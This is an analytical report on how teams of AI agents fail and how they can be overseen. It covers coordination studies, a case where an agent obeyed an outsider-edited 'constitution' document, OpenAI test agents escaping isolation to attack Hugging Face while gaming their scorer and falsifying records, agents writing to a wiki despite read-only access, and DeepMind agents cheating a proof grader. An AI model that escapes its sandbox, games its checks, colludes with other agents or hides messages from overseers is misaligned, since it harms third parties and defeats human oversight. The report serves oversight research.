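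Cemri and colleagues then reorganized ChatDev without changing the underlying model. Clearer roles raised its success on a set of programming tasks from 25 to 34.4 per cent. In another version, the team could finish only after a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, and success rose to 40.6 per cent. Poor organization therefore accounted for part of the trouble, but not all of it, since even the better-organized team failed at most of the tasks.

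The failure rates don't show how much harm came from using a team, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. Xu and colleagues, cited in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), tested this more directly by giving single agents the same tools and information as teams. The single agents often did as well or better, at much lower cost.

The 14 categories also leave out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) gathered examples from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Of 50 randomly chosen examples, 39 fitted none of Cemri and colleagues' categories. The paper proposes 65 types instead, but acknowledges that the older list distinguishes more finely between failures of coordination.

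Race conditions like the one behind Amazon's outage are also hard to find in these traces. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the 1,242 traces in a public release of the data for one kind of timing error and found none. But the traces record conversations and tool use, whereas such errors show up in records of changes to shared data. The result therefore does not show that agents editing the same files would avoid these errors.

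The agent teams that Cemri and colleagues studied each had a shared coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Some failures occur only in this arrangement, and others have to be judged differently. For example, an agent that withholds a budget from a colleague in the same company is making a mistake, but withholding it from a seller's agent is part of its job, even though the negotiation may fail as a result.

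Experts who agree on the type of failure may still disagree about which agent caused it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked people with professional experience of AI to mark the steps that had caused a team of agents to fail. It treats their disagreements as reasonable, because they may have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. If one agent gives vague instructions and another doesn't ask for clarification, either could have prevented the failure, and a reader can't tell from even a complete log which one should have.

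### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose ten agents each perform one step of a job, each step is right 98 per cent of the time, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. With a hundred steps it falls to about 13 per cent, although each agent is as reliable as before.

If a checker catches three quarters of the errors and has them corrected, the share of steps with an error falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent, and ten steps all succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A second checker that catches three quarters of the remaining errors raises this to nearly 99 per cent.

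This assumes that the checkers are equally good at finding every kind of error. Suppose instead that half the errors come from an ambiguous instruction that the workers and checkers all misread in the same way. The checkers will approve all of those errors and can catch three quarters of the rest.

| Arrangement | Steps still wrong | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 2% | 81.7% |
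| One checker, no shared mistakes | 0.5% | 95.1% |
| Two checkers, no shared mistakes | 0.125% | 98.8% |
| One checker, half the mistakes shared | 1.25% | 88.2% |
| Two checkers, half the mistakes shared | 1.06% | 89.9% |

With the shared misreading, no number of checkers could raise the last figure above 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent. Rewriting the instruction would help more than adding a third checker. Buying the checker from another company may not help much, since different models often make the same mistakes.

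Errors can also be shared between steps. In the extreme case, either one misunderstanding spoils all ten steps or every step succeeds, so the job succeeds 98 per cent of the time instead of 82 per cent. The failures are harder to notice, however, because all ten agents agree with one another and an overseer who compares their work will find no inconsistency. Real errors probably lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared, so multiplying reliabilities gives only a rough guide to how a particular team will do.

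### With and without a coordinating agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team to test how much a team's organization matters. In an independent team, the agents work without contact and the system combines their results at the end. In a centralized team, a coordinating agent distributes the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents message one another directly. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

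The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, test and way of organizing the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. The six tests ranged from web research to software engineering. The researchers gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so differences in the results should come mainly from how the agents were organized.

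Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the coordinator, which can stop a mistake before it enters the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a coordinator as a checker that catches a fixed share of independent errors. In such a model, catching about 74 per cent of them would roughly account for the drop from 17.2 to 4.4.

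The figure of 17.2 measures errors in the records of the agents' work, not how often teams failed. An agent that fails even one task in ten couldn't fail 17 times as often in a team. Kim and colleagues also found that error amplification did not significantly predict a system's performance, so a manager shouldn't choose a team on this number alone.

The worst figure came from the agents that never communicated. Their errors got through because no agent checked the results before the system combined them. A linked team with a good coordinator therefore handled errors better than a set of isolated agents. The coordinator also gives a human overseer one place to see what each agent is doing. But a coordinator that misunderstands the task can pass the misunderstanding to the whole team.

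Performance depended heavily on the task. The largest gain was at financial analysis that divides easily into parts, where a centralized team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. Decentralized teams did 9.2 per cent better at searching the web. But every kind of team did between 39 and 70 per cent worse at planning in which each step depends on the last. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score. If a single agent succeeded at 40 per cent of tasks, a team that did 80.8 per cent better would succeed at about 72 per cent, and a team that did 70 per cent worse would succeed at 12 per cent.

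Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to what agents have to leave out when they communicate. A single agent has access to the whole history of the task, while the members of a team work from one another's summaries. Writing and reading those summaries also uses up part of the budget. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding more agents tended to make the results worse.

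The fixed budget makes this a fair test of organization, but companies often give teams larger budgets. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that agents used 15 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Their statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best organization for a task in 87 per cent of the cases they held back for testing. These results concern only success at set tasks, and a team can complete its task while doing something its owner would have forbidden.

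### Conventions that no agent chose

A team can also develop habits that its members didn't start with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had agents play a simple naming game in groups of between 24 and 200. In each round, the program paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name, such as a letter, from the same list. They gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The researchers used three versions of Meta's Llama, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

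The groups repeatedly settled on a single name, although each agent could see only its own games. They also favoured some names over others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference.

In a simplified example, agents with no history choose M and Q equally often, but after a mismatch they are slightly more likely to switch to Q than to M. A test of one new agent finds no bias. In a group, though, each round of mismatches leaves a few more agents using Q. This makes Q more likely to match, and eventually every agent uses it. To find the bias in advance, someone would have to test single agents with many different histories or test the group.

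Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group adopted that name. The number required varied with the model and with the name the group had already settled on. An attacker might be able to change a group's habits in the same way, without altering the existing agents.

Barrie and Törnberg replied in 2025 that the models might have recognized the game, which is well known in social science, and reproduced its usual outcome from their training data. This objection weakens the claim that the agents invented a convention. It matters less to an overseer, who needs to know whether a group will behave differently from its members and may not care where the behaviour came from. A more serious limitation is that the agents were choosing meaningless names, so the experiment doesn't show that a group would develop a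 bias in, say, hiring or lending.

A vocabulary that agents share can drift away from what people understand. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over items such as books and hats. When both programs in a pair kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, because the training rewarded good bargains but not readable English. The researchers therefore let only one of them learn. Some newspapers exaggerated this into a story about an AI that had invented a secret language and had to be shut down.

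Most language-model agents don't retrain themselves as they work, but they can pick up abbreviations from one another's messages and stored notes. Suppose the agents in an accounts department begin to write "blue" for invoices they have decided to skip. A manager could read every message and still not learn that they are skipping invoices. This can happen without any agent intending secrecy. Agents can also deliberately hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography, and Hammond and colleagues list this as a form of collusion.

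An expert in the Delphi study thought that proper transparency and interpretability could deal with agents that invent their own languages. Someone who owns all the agents can do something about the problem by making them use forms with fixed fields, or by regularly asking an outsider to explain a sample of their messages. But someone who owns only one agent can't impose such rules on other people's agents.

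### Two weeks in a live laboratory

The experiments described so far used set tasks or games. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues instead gave agents email accounts, lasting memory, and access to a command line and a shared chat, and 20 AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests and others tried to cause trouble. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

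In one case, a researcher who was not an agent's owner persuaded it to adopt a "constitution" for the chat group. The agent's memory contained a link to this document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added instructions disguised as special holidays. The agent followed them, and it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat. It also shared the link with another agent unprompted, which extended the researcher's influence to one the researcher hadn't approached.

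The danger was in a document outside both agents, so an inspector who examined the second agent's model would have found nothing wrong. The document's contents could also change after either owner had checked it. A false file had misled agents in the AI Village in a similar way, but that was an accident, whereas here an attacker could keep rewriting the file.

In another case, a researcher asked two agents to relay messages and respond to each other. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Usage that low over that many days might not have triggered a spending limit. Each reply was a reasonable answer to the message before it, but the instruction didn't include a stopping point and neither agent set one.

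Connecting agents sometimes helped. Two agents compared notes about a suspicious request that both had received and agreed to be more careful. Messages between agents can therefore spread caution as well as unsafe instructions, much as Brown and Duguid said the internet spreads the remedy along with the virus.

The study reports 11 selected cases. The researchers were looking for failures, several of them were experts in finding them, and they had set up the agents themselves. They also had no comparison group of agents working alone. The cases are good evidence that these failures can occur with real tools and fairly recent models, but they can't be used to estimate how often a company's own agents would fail in normal use.

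### Which problems stronger models may solve

Several of these experiments used old models. Today's models keep track of long conversations much better than the GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in Cemri and colleagues' traces, so some of those failures have probably become rarer. The table separates results that depend largely on a model's ability from those that come from how the group is arranged. This division is a judgement, since none of the four studies repeated its experiments with every later model.

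| Experiment | Models | May fade with stronger models | Concerns structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5, CodeLlama | Forgetting the conversation and repeating steps | Nobody has the job of checking the overall goal |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The number of errors each agent makes | Errors pass through when no agent checks them |
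| Ashery and colleagues | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Which name a group settles on | Tests of single agents miss the group's preference |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | Obeying strangers and failing to notice a pointless loop | Agents take instructions from a document that outsiders can edit |

More capable models are not necessarily better at correcting one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models remained more independent. It suggests that a more capable model gives more persuasive reasons, so the others defer to it even when it is wrong. The order in which agents spoke still affected the outcome. This is a position paper, written to argue for a view, so its results need independent confirmation.

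In Kim and colleagues' tests, average performance rose with the models' general ability, however the agents were organized. The two findings are compatible, because a stronger team can make fewer mistakes and still be less likely to notice the ones it makes. Failures would then be rarer but harder for an overseer to detect, because agreement among the agents would no longer be a sign that they had checked anything.

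Stronger models may also make some teams unnecessary, since Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helped least where a single agent was already good. The owner of a single agent has only one log to read and one machine to stop. But this solution is available only to someone who controls the whole job. A shop that replaces its team of agents with one will still have to deal with the agents that its customers and suppliers send.

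## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 language-model agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the others. The agents escaped their test environment, found one another and worked together for days before OpenAI understood what was happening.

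The two fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's own investigation and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR report, two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free computing credits, but OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July.

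### From a note in May to an attack in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

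Accounts differ on how long the agents had been in contact because they describe two different message boards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, whereas METR dates the main board used in the attack to the evening of 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the earlier board began on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents in an internal service that many of them shared. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt that service in early July, but the habit persisted, and agents started a new board on 8 July. These agents had never seen the old messages, though OpenAI had trained their model while the old board existed.

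| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym but advised that they need not stop the test |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the shared service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing |
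| 8 July | Started a new board | OpenAI has reported no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and locked the agents out |
| 16 July | Were targeting OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 and 20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the attack |

### Who noticed first

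Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. It first tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an open model on its own computers and completed the analysis in hours instead of days.

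OpenAI had more information but didn't put it together. Its staff had identified the improvised message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later either did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings, which are easier to recognize in hindsight. One agent leaving a note for another looks like a curiosity, and the practice becomes dangerous only when hundreds of agents read the notes and act on them.

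On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's network led its staff to files containing Hugging Face login credentials. According to its technical report, OpenAI passed these on and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had taken them (see also Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

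By then it was 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. Hugging Face had seen the attack but did not know who owned the agents, and OpenAI, their owner, had not seen it.

### Why the agents did it

In late July the agents seemed to have been looking for the answers to their test, and Fortune (2026) reported this. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to have been trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work.

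ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce a correct flag without solving the task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would examine their records and reject such a flag. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

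The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier. As with the contact list in the AI Village, a false belief spread through the group and kept the agents busy. An agent that submitted its flag and passed could not easily correct the others, because submitting ended its run.

METR ran an AI classifier on 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It identified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap, so the earlier explanation was incomplete but had some basis.

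### How 1,200 agents organized themselves

The main board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

About ten hours after the board began, the first agent handed its notes to a newer one that had the same task and a larger budget. METR estimates that this successor sent about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments down, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it.

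The agents also invented rules. They could post HOLD to stop others from interfering with shared work, or VETO to block a proposal. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. These rules did not always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied.

Many agents did work that could not help them. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help other agents. One agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, then wrote that "continuity and fairness says go".

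### What one agent's record could show

An overseer who read a single agent's record could have seen that something was badly wrong, because the agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that they were attacking another company and that this was outside their task. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate what they would have caught in July.

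A single record showed much less about the group. For example, an agent that wrecked its own run would have looked defective to anyone who didn't know that other agents had recruited it for an experiment.

METR's investigation depended heavily on having nearly all the records. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. They understood a good deal about how individual agents reasoned, but were still "very unsure how sophisticated this coordination was". They also mistook PHASEONE, a term on the board, for a stage of some project. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them nearly all the relevant transcripts, about 1,300. They could then trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had sent them, and they learned that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, usually the successor that was handing out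 much of the work.

The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified part of the record in at least 96 transcripts. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but successful large-scale falsification would, by design, be hard to detect. The transcripts also did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

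People could not have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attackers ran on. The reviewing agents made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR did not catch them lying, but says it isn't confident that it would have.

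The message board was the only place where much of the group's activity could be seen together. That supports Google DeepMind's argument for open channels between agents, although the board helped only once somebody looked at it. To Hugging Face, however, the several hundred agents could look like one. Its technical timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and describes the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent".

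### The agents that stayed out

Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. A few refused. OpenAI reports that one called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another saw that a different agent had uploaded malicious files and decided to avoid the whole activity.

Other agents refused to take certain actions but kept attacking. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. METR thinks both were probably taking part in the hacking.

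None of the agents told a human. In its search, METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, some saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the board instead. The refusals therefore gave OpenAI no warning. If its staff had checked one of the agents that refused, they would have found good behaviour, and could have learned of the attack only by reading what that agent had seen.

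### Would one agent have been enough?

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance. On this reading, the number of agents matters less, because a single capable agent could have escaped through the same gaps.

Several facts support this. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and the first way into the company's systems the next morning. The usual protections were also missing. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could make them over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June could have stopped it without understanding anything about groups of agents.

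Other facts suggest that the agents influenced one another. The agent that found the credentials was probably following up a request that another agent had posted on the board for its own purposes. A third agent reproduced the first way in and shared it, and the proportion of agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Agents also made one another less hesitant. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused over the same concern until it received a message saying "GO".

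METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is the strongest evidence that acting as a group mattered, but the milestones METR lists concern the projects to fool the scorer and the tools that supported them, not the break-in at Hugging Face. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found the general method of cheating that they wanted.

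Having many agents and letting them communicate are separate dangers. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a way into a company. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 per cent, whether or not they can communicate. An average of 1.2 agents would get in without communication, but if the agents can communicate, the first to succeed can show the others how. A large number of agents can therefore make a breach likely, which is one argument for proposals to limit the number of agents, and communication makes the breach much larger.

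Giving the same tasks to the same number of agents, with no way to communicate, could help settle the question. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has closed off access to it. On the present evidence, one agent could probably have broken into Hugging Face, but it is much less likely that one agent could have spread so far in a weekend. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that it had failed at alignment (keeping models to the aims their developers intend) as much as at security.

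The attack's decline also doesn't show how much the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary agents stopped along with them. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended these runs, but does not know what it was. Activity then dropped sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

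### The pauses that followed

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests after investigating the alert of 19 July. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Reid and colleagues had warned that stopping one agent may leave others running, and the same problem can arise with copies of a model.

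The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming. OpenAI said the work had caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. A pause within half an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first server to wide control of several clusters. OpenAI eventually wants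 severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

OpenAI could order these pauses because it owned every agent. Hugging Face could only lock them out, and over the next six days the agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

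## Google DeepMind's test of one hundred research agents

OpenAI's agents built a message board even though the company had tried to keep them apart. In a study published on 3 September 2026, Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a message board, a shared library and private messages, and told them to collaborate on mathematics. Some of them cheated, and others tried to stop the cheating. The best argument that a network can be easier to oversee than a single machine is that its members can check each other, and many of these agents did so without being told to.

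### How the agents began to cheat

tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues ran all 100 agents on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had the same core instructions but different mathematical specialities, and the researchers presented them as peers at a scientific conference. Their 71 problems ranged from easy exercises to conjectures that nobody has proved. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

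Any agent could post on the board or write privately to any other. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it to the library, where every agent could study it. The agents could also send complaints to the organisers.

The agents' instructions warned that the grader would detect cheating and give it no credit. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) explains that the grader looked for forbidden commands, compared parts of the code and checked that the rest compiled, but did not fully check that a proof established the intended statement. The first agent to get a proof accepted permanently closed that problem to the others.

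According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the run started at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a way to make a problem trivially true while leaving its wording intact. The grader accepted the result. By 12:43 the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

The trick spread in large part through the library, where agents trying to learn good technique found false proofs and worked it out from them. Some passed it on in private messages. The researchers later sorted the agents into four groups.

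| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used the trick |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The converts changed their minds after seeing other agents cheat successfully. One noticed that other agents' false proofs were passing and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another tried to compete honestly but gave up after cheats kept taking the problems it was working on. Agents could therefore learn from an open library both how to break the rule and that nobody was enforcing it.

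An overseer could have spotted the trouble by counting solved problems, without reading any messages. The agents solved about 39 problems an hour while they were honest and more than 70 an hour afterwards, when the remaining problems should have been the hardest. That increase would have been enough reason to stop the run and check a few proofs.

### What the objectors achieved

After losing a difficult problem, prover-beta examined the library and found the false proofs. It warned three other agents privately, filed formal complaints and stopped working until the organisers put things right. Prover-rho confirmed on its own copy of the system that the trick worked but did not submit a false proof. It posted a warning on the public board, filed a report and quit. Other agents demanded that the organisers revoke the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

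Several agents also suggested repairs to the grader, and Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 472* that some of these agents had cheated. They sensibly proposed having the grader check that the statement proved at the end was the one set at the beginning, instead of adding more commands to the forbidden list.

None of this stopped the cheating, even though the 24 objectors outnumbered the 14 cheats. A single false proof could close a problem, and the objectors couldn't remove the proof, reopen the problem or block another agent. The researchers read the complaints only after the run. An agent that stopped work in protest may even have helped the cheats by leaving them with one less competitor.

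Some agents may also have behaved well because they thought they were being tested. One, called prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but also reports that the researchers set out to study collaboration and that nobody had planned a test of cheating. Either way, an agent that thinks its honesty is being tested may object more readily than one that thinks it is doing ordinary work.

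### Are open channels safer than none?

Paglieri and colleagues blamed "a failure of institutional design", since the agents could recognise cheating but had no means to act on it. They did not think a better grader would be enough, because agents would look for flaws faster and more persistently than people could fix them. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, they proposed similar arrangements for agents, including penalties that start small and rules that the participants help to make.

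They also advised developers to give agents attractive, structured channels and to monitor those channels. They argued that denying agents legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*

OpenAI's agents had done the same before the attack on Hugging Face, and they did it elsewhere too. Clark writes that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, written around mid-June 2026 by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their research task allowed them to read the internet but not to write on it, and they found a way to write using their read access. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

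These cases show that a badly enforced ban can lead agents to communicate where people don't see it. They don't show how often bans fail, because nobody writes about agents that stay isolated. Both cases involved the agents of one company, and in both the agents could still leave messages where others would find them. Telling agents not to communicate is a much weaker measure than removing every such place, though the wiki suggests removing them all is difficult.

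DeepMind's experiment can't settle the matter either, because the reports describe no comparison group without communication channels. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. It wouldn't have stopped prover-theta, which found the flaw by itself, but other agents learned the trick from the library, so without the library fewer agents would probably have cheated. There might still have been as many false proofs, because all the agents drew on one pool of problems, and a single cheating agent that needed a minute for each could have finished the last 34 in about half an hour.

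The experiment also did not test the monitoring that the paper recommends. Nobody intervened during the run or punished any agents, so those that cheated had no reason to hide it. If people had been removing false proofs and penalising the agents responsible, some agents might have moved their conversation outside the official channel. Such a channel is most useful to overseers if agents keep using it for things they would be punished for, which has yet to be shown.

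Monitoring would also have had to be quick. The trick spread and used up the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert, even an alert at the first false proof might not have led to a pause until just after the last problem was used up.

### What a fair comparison would need

A controlled experiment would give the same problems, flawed grader and computing budget to groups that differed only in how they could communicate. One group would have no communication channels, and another would have the three that DeepMind provided. In a third, someone would read the messages as they arrived. In a fourth, agents could also challenge a proof and have it suspended until somebody checked it. A single agent with the whole budget should attempt the same problems, so that the experiment also compares networks with a single agent.

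The model matters as much as the channels. All of DeepMind's agents ran on Gemini, so the results can't show whether a mixed group would contain more objectors or fewer. To find out, researchers would have to run each arrangement with one model and again with several.

They would also need many runs. Agents in the same run influence each other, so for this purpose a run with 100 agents counts as one observation, not 100. Testing each of four arrangements with two choices of models, 20 times per combination, would take 160 runs and 16,000 agents. tbreak reports that the split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but measuring the channels' effect would require runs without them.

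A startup called Emergence has tried part of this. It built seven identical simulated worlds, populated each with agents running on a different model, and observed them for 16 days, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). This is a good way to look for differences between models, but with only one world per model, a difference could also come from chance, and the published findings are the company's own.

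Besides counting false proofs, the researchers should record how long it took a person to learn of the cheating, how often agents accused others that had not cheated, and whether any agents built a hidden channel. False accusations matter because an arrangement that caught every cheat by suspending half the honest proofs would not be much of an improvement.

### Why a network might be easier to oversee

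When a single machine does a whole job, people can see only its instructions, its results and whatever reasoning it writes down. If several machines divide the job, they have to pass work to one another, and an overseer can record and inspect each exchange. People can also limit each machine's access to what its part requires. And the machines can check one another's work, whereas a machine that checks its own work is likely to repeat its mistakes.

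DeepMind's figures show how valuable these checks could be. Of the 38 agents that noticed the trick, 24 objected. If each agent that noticed a fraud had that chance of objecting, and decided independently, at least one of three such agents would object about 95 per cent of the time, and one objection is enough for an overseer who is listening.

The engineer Eric Drexler, whose earlier writing on nanotechnology had introduced the "gray goo" that alarmed Bill Joy, argued for networks of this kind before language-model agents existed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, wrote that people could have AI with a full range of abilities without building one all-purpose agent. They could combine many services, each with a limited task, and some of these services would develop new ones. He argued that people should limit what a system is for, which does not require limiting what it knows.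 In his main example, a translation system may need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but its task is still only to translate.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay in which Drexler adapts part of the report, describes how such systems could handle a large project. Suppose a city wants new bus timetables. Several AI systems propose timetables and criticise each other's, and the councillors, advised by other systems, choose one. Separate agents then draw up the drivers' shifts, update the signs and notify passengers, while another system watches the budget and reports to the council. No machine has both the plan and the means to carry it out, and the council can change the plan at any stage.

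Drexler answers the usual objection, that very capable systems would collude against the people using them, by arguing that collusion depends on conditions designers can control. DeepMind's experiment met few of the conditions he thinks make collusion difficult.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | Did DeepMind's agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Many participants would have to collude | No. There were 100 agents, but one could cheat alone |
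| A single defector can ruin the scheme | No. The cheating succeeded despite 24 objectors |
| The participants differ in history and aims | Partly. They competed for problems but shared a model and core instructions |
| They can communicate only in limited ways | No. Any agent could write to any other |
| They make single decisions that others can't easily observe | No. They acted repeatedly and could see which proofs passed |
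| They don't share knowledge of the situation | Partly. They had the same instructions, but 62 never noticed the trick |

The experiment was therefore not a fair test of Drexler's design, and the cheating does not refute it. The cheating agents were also competing for the same problems, so their behaviour was only partly collusion. The most useful change would have been to let one objection suspend a proof until somebody checked it, since 24 objectors would then have been more than enough to trigger a check.

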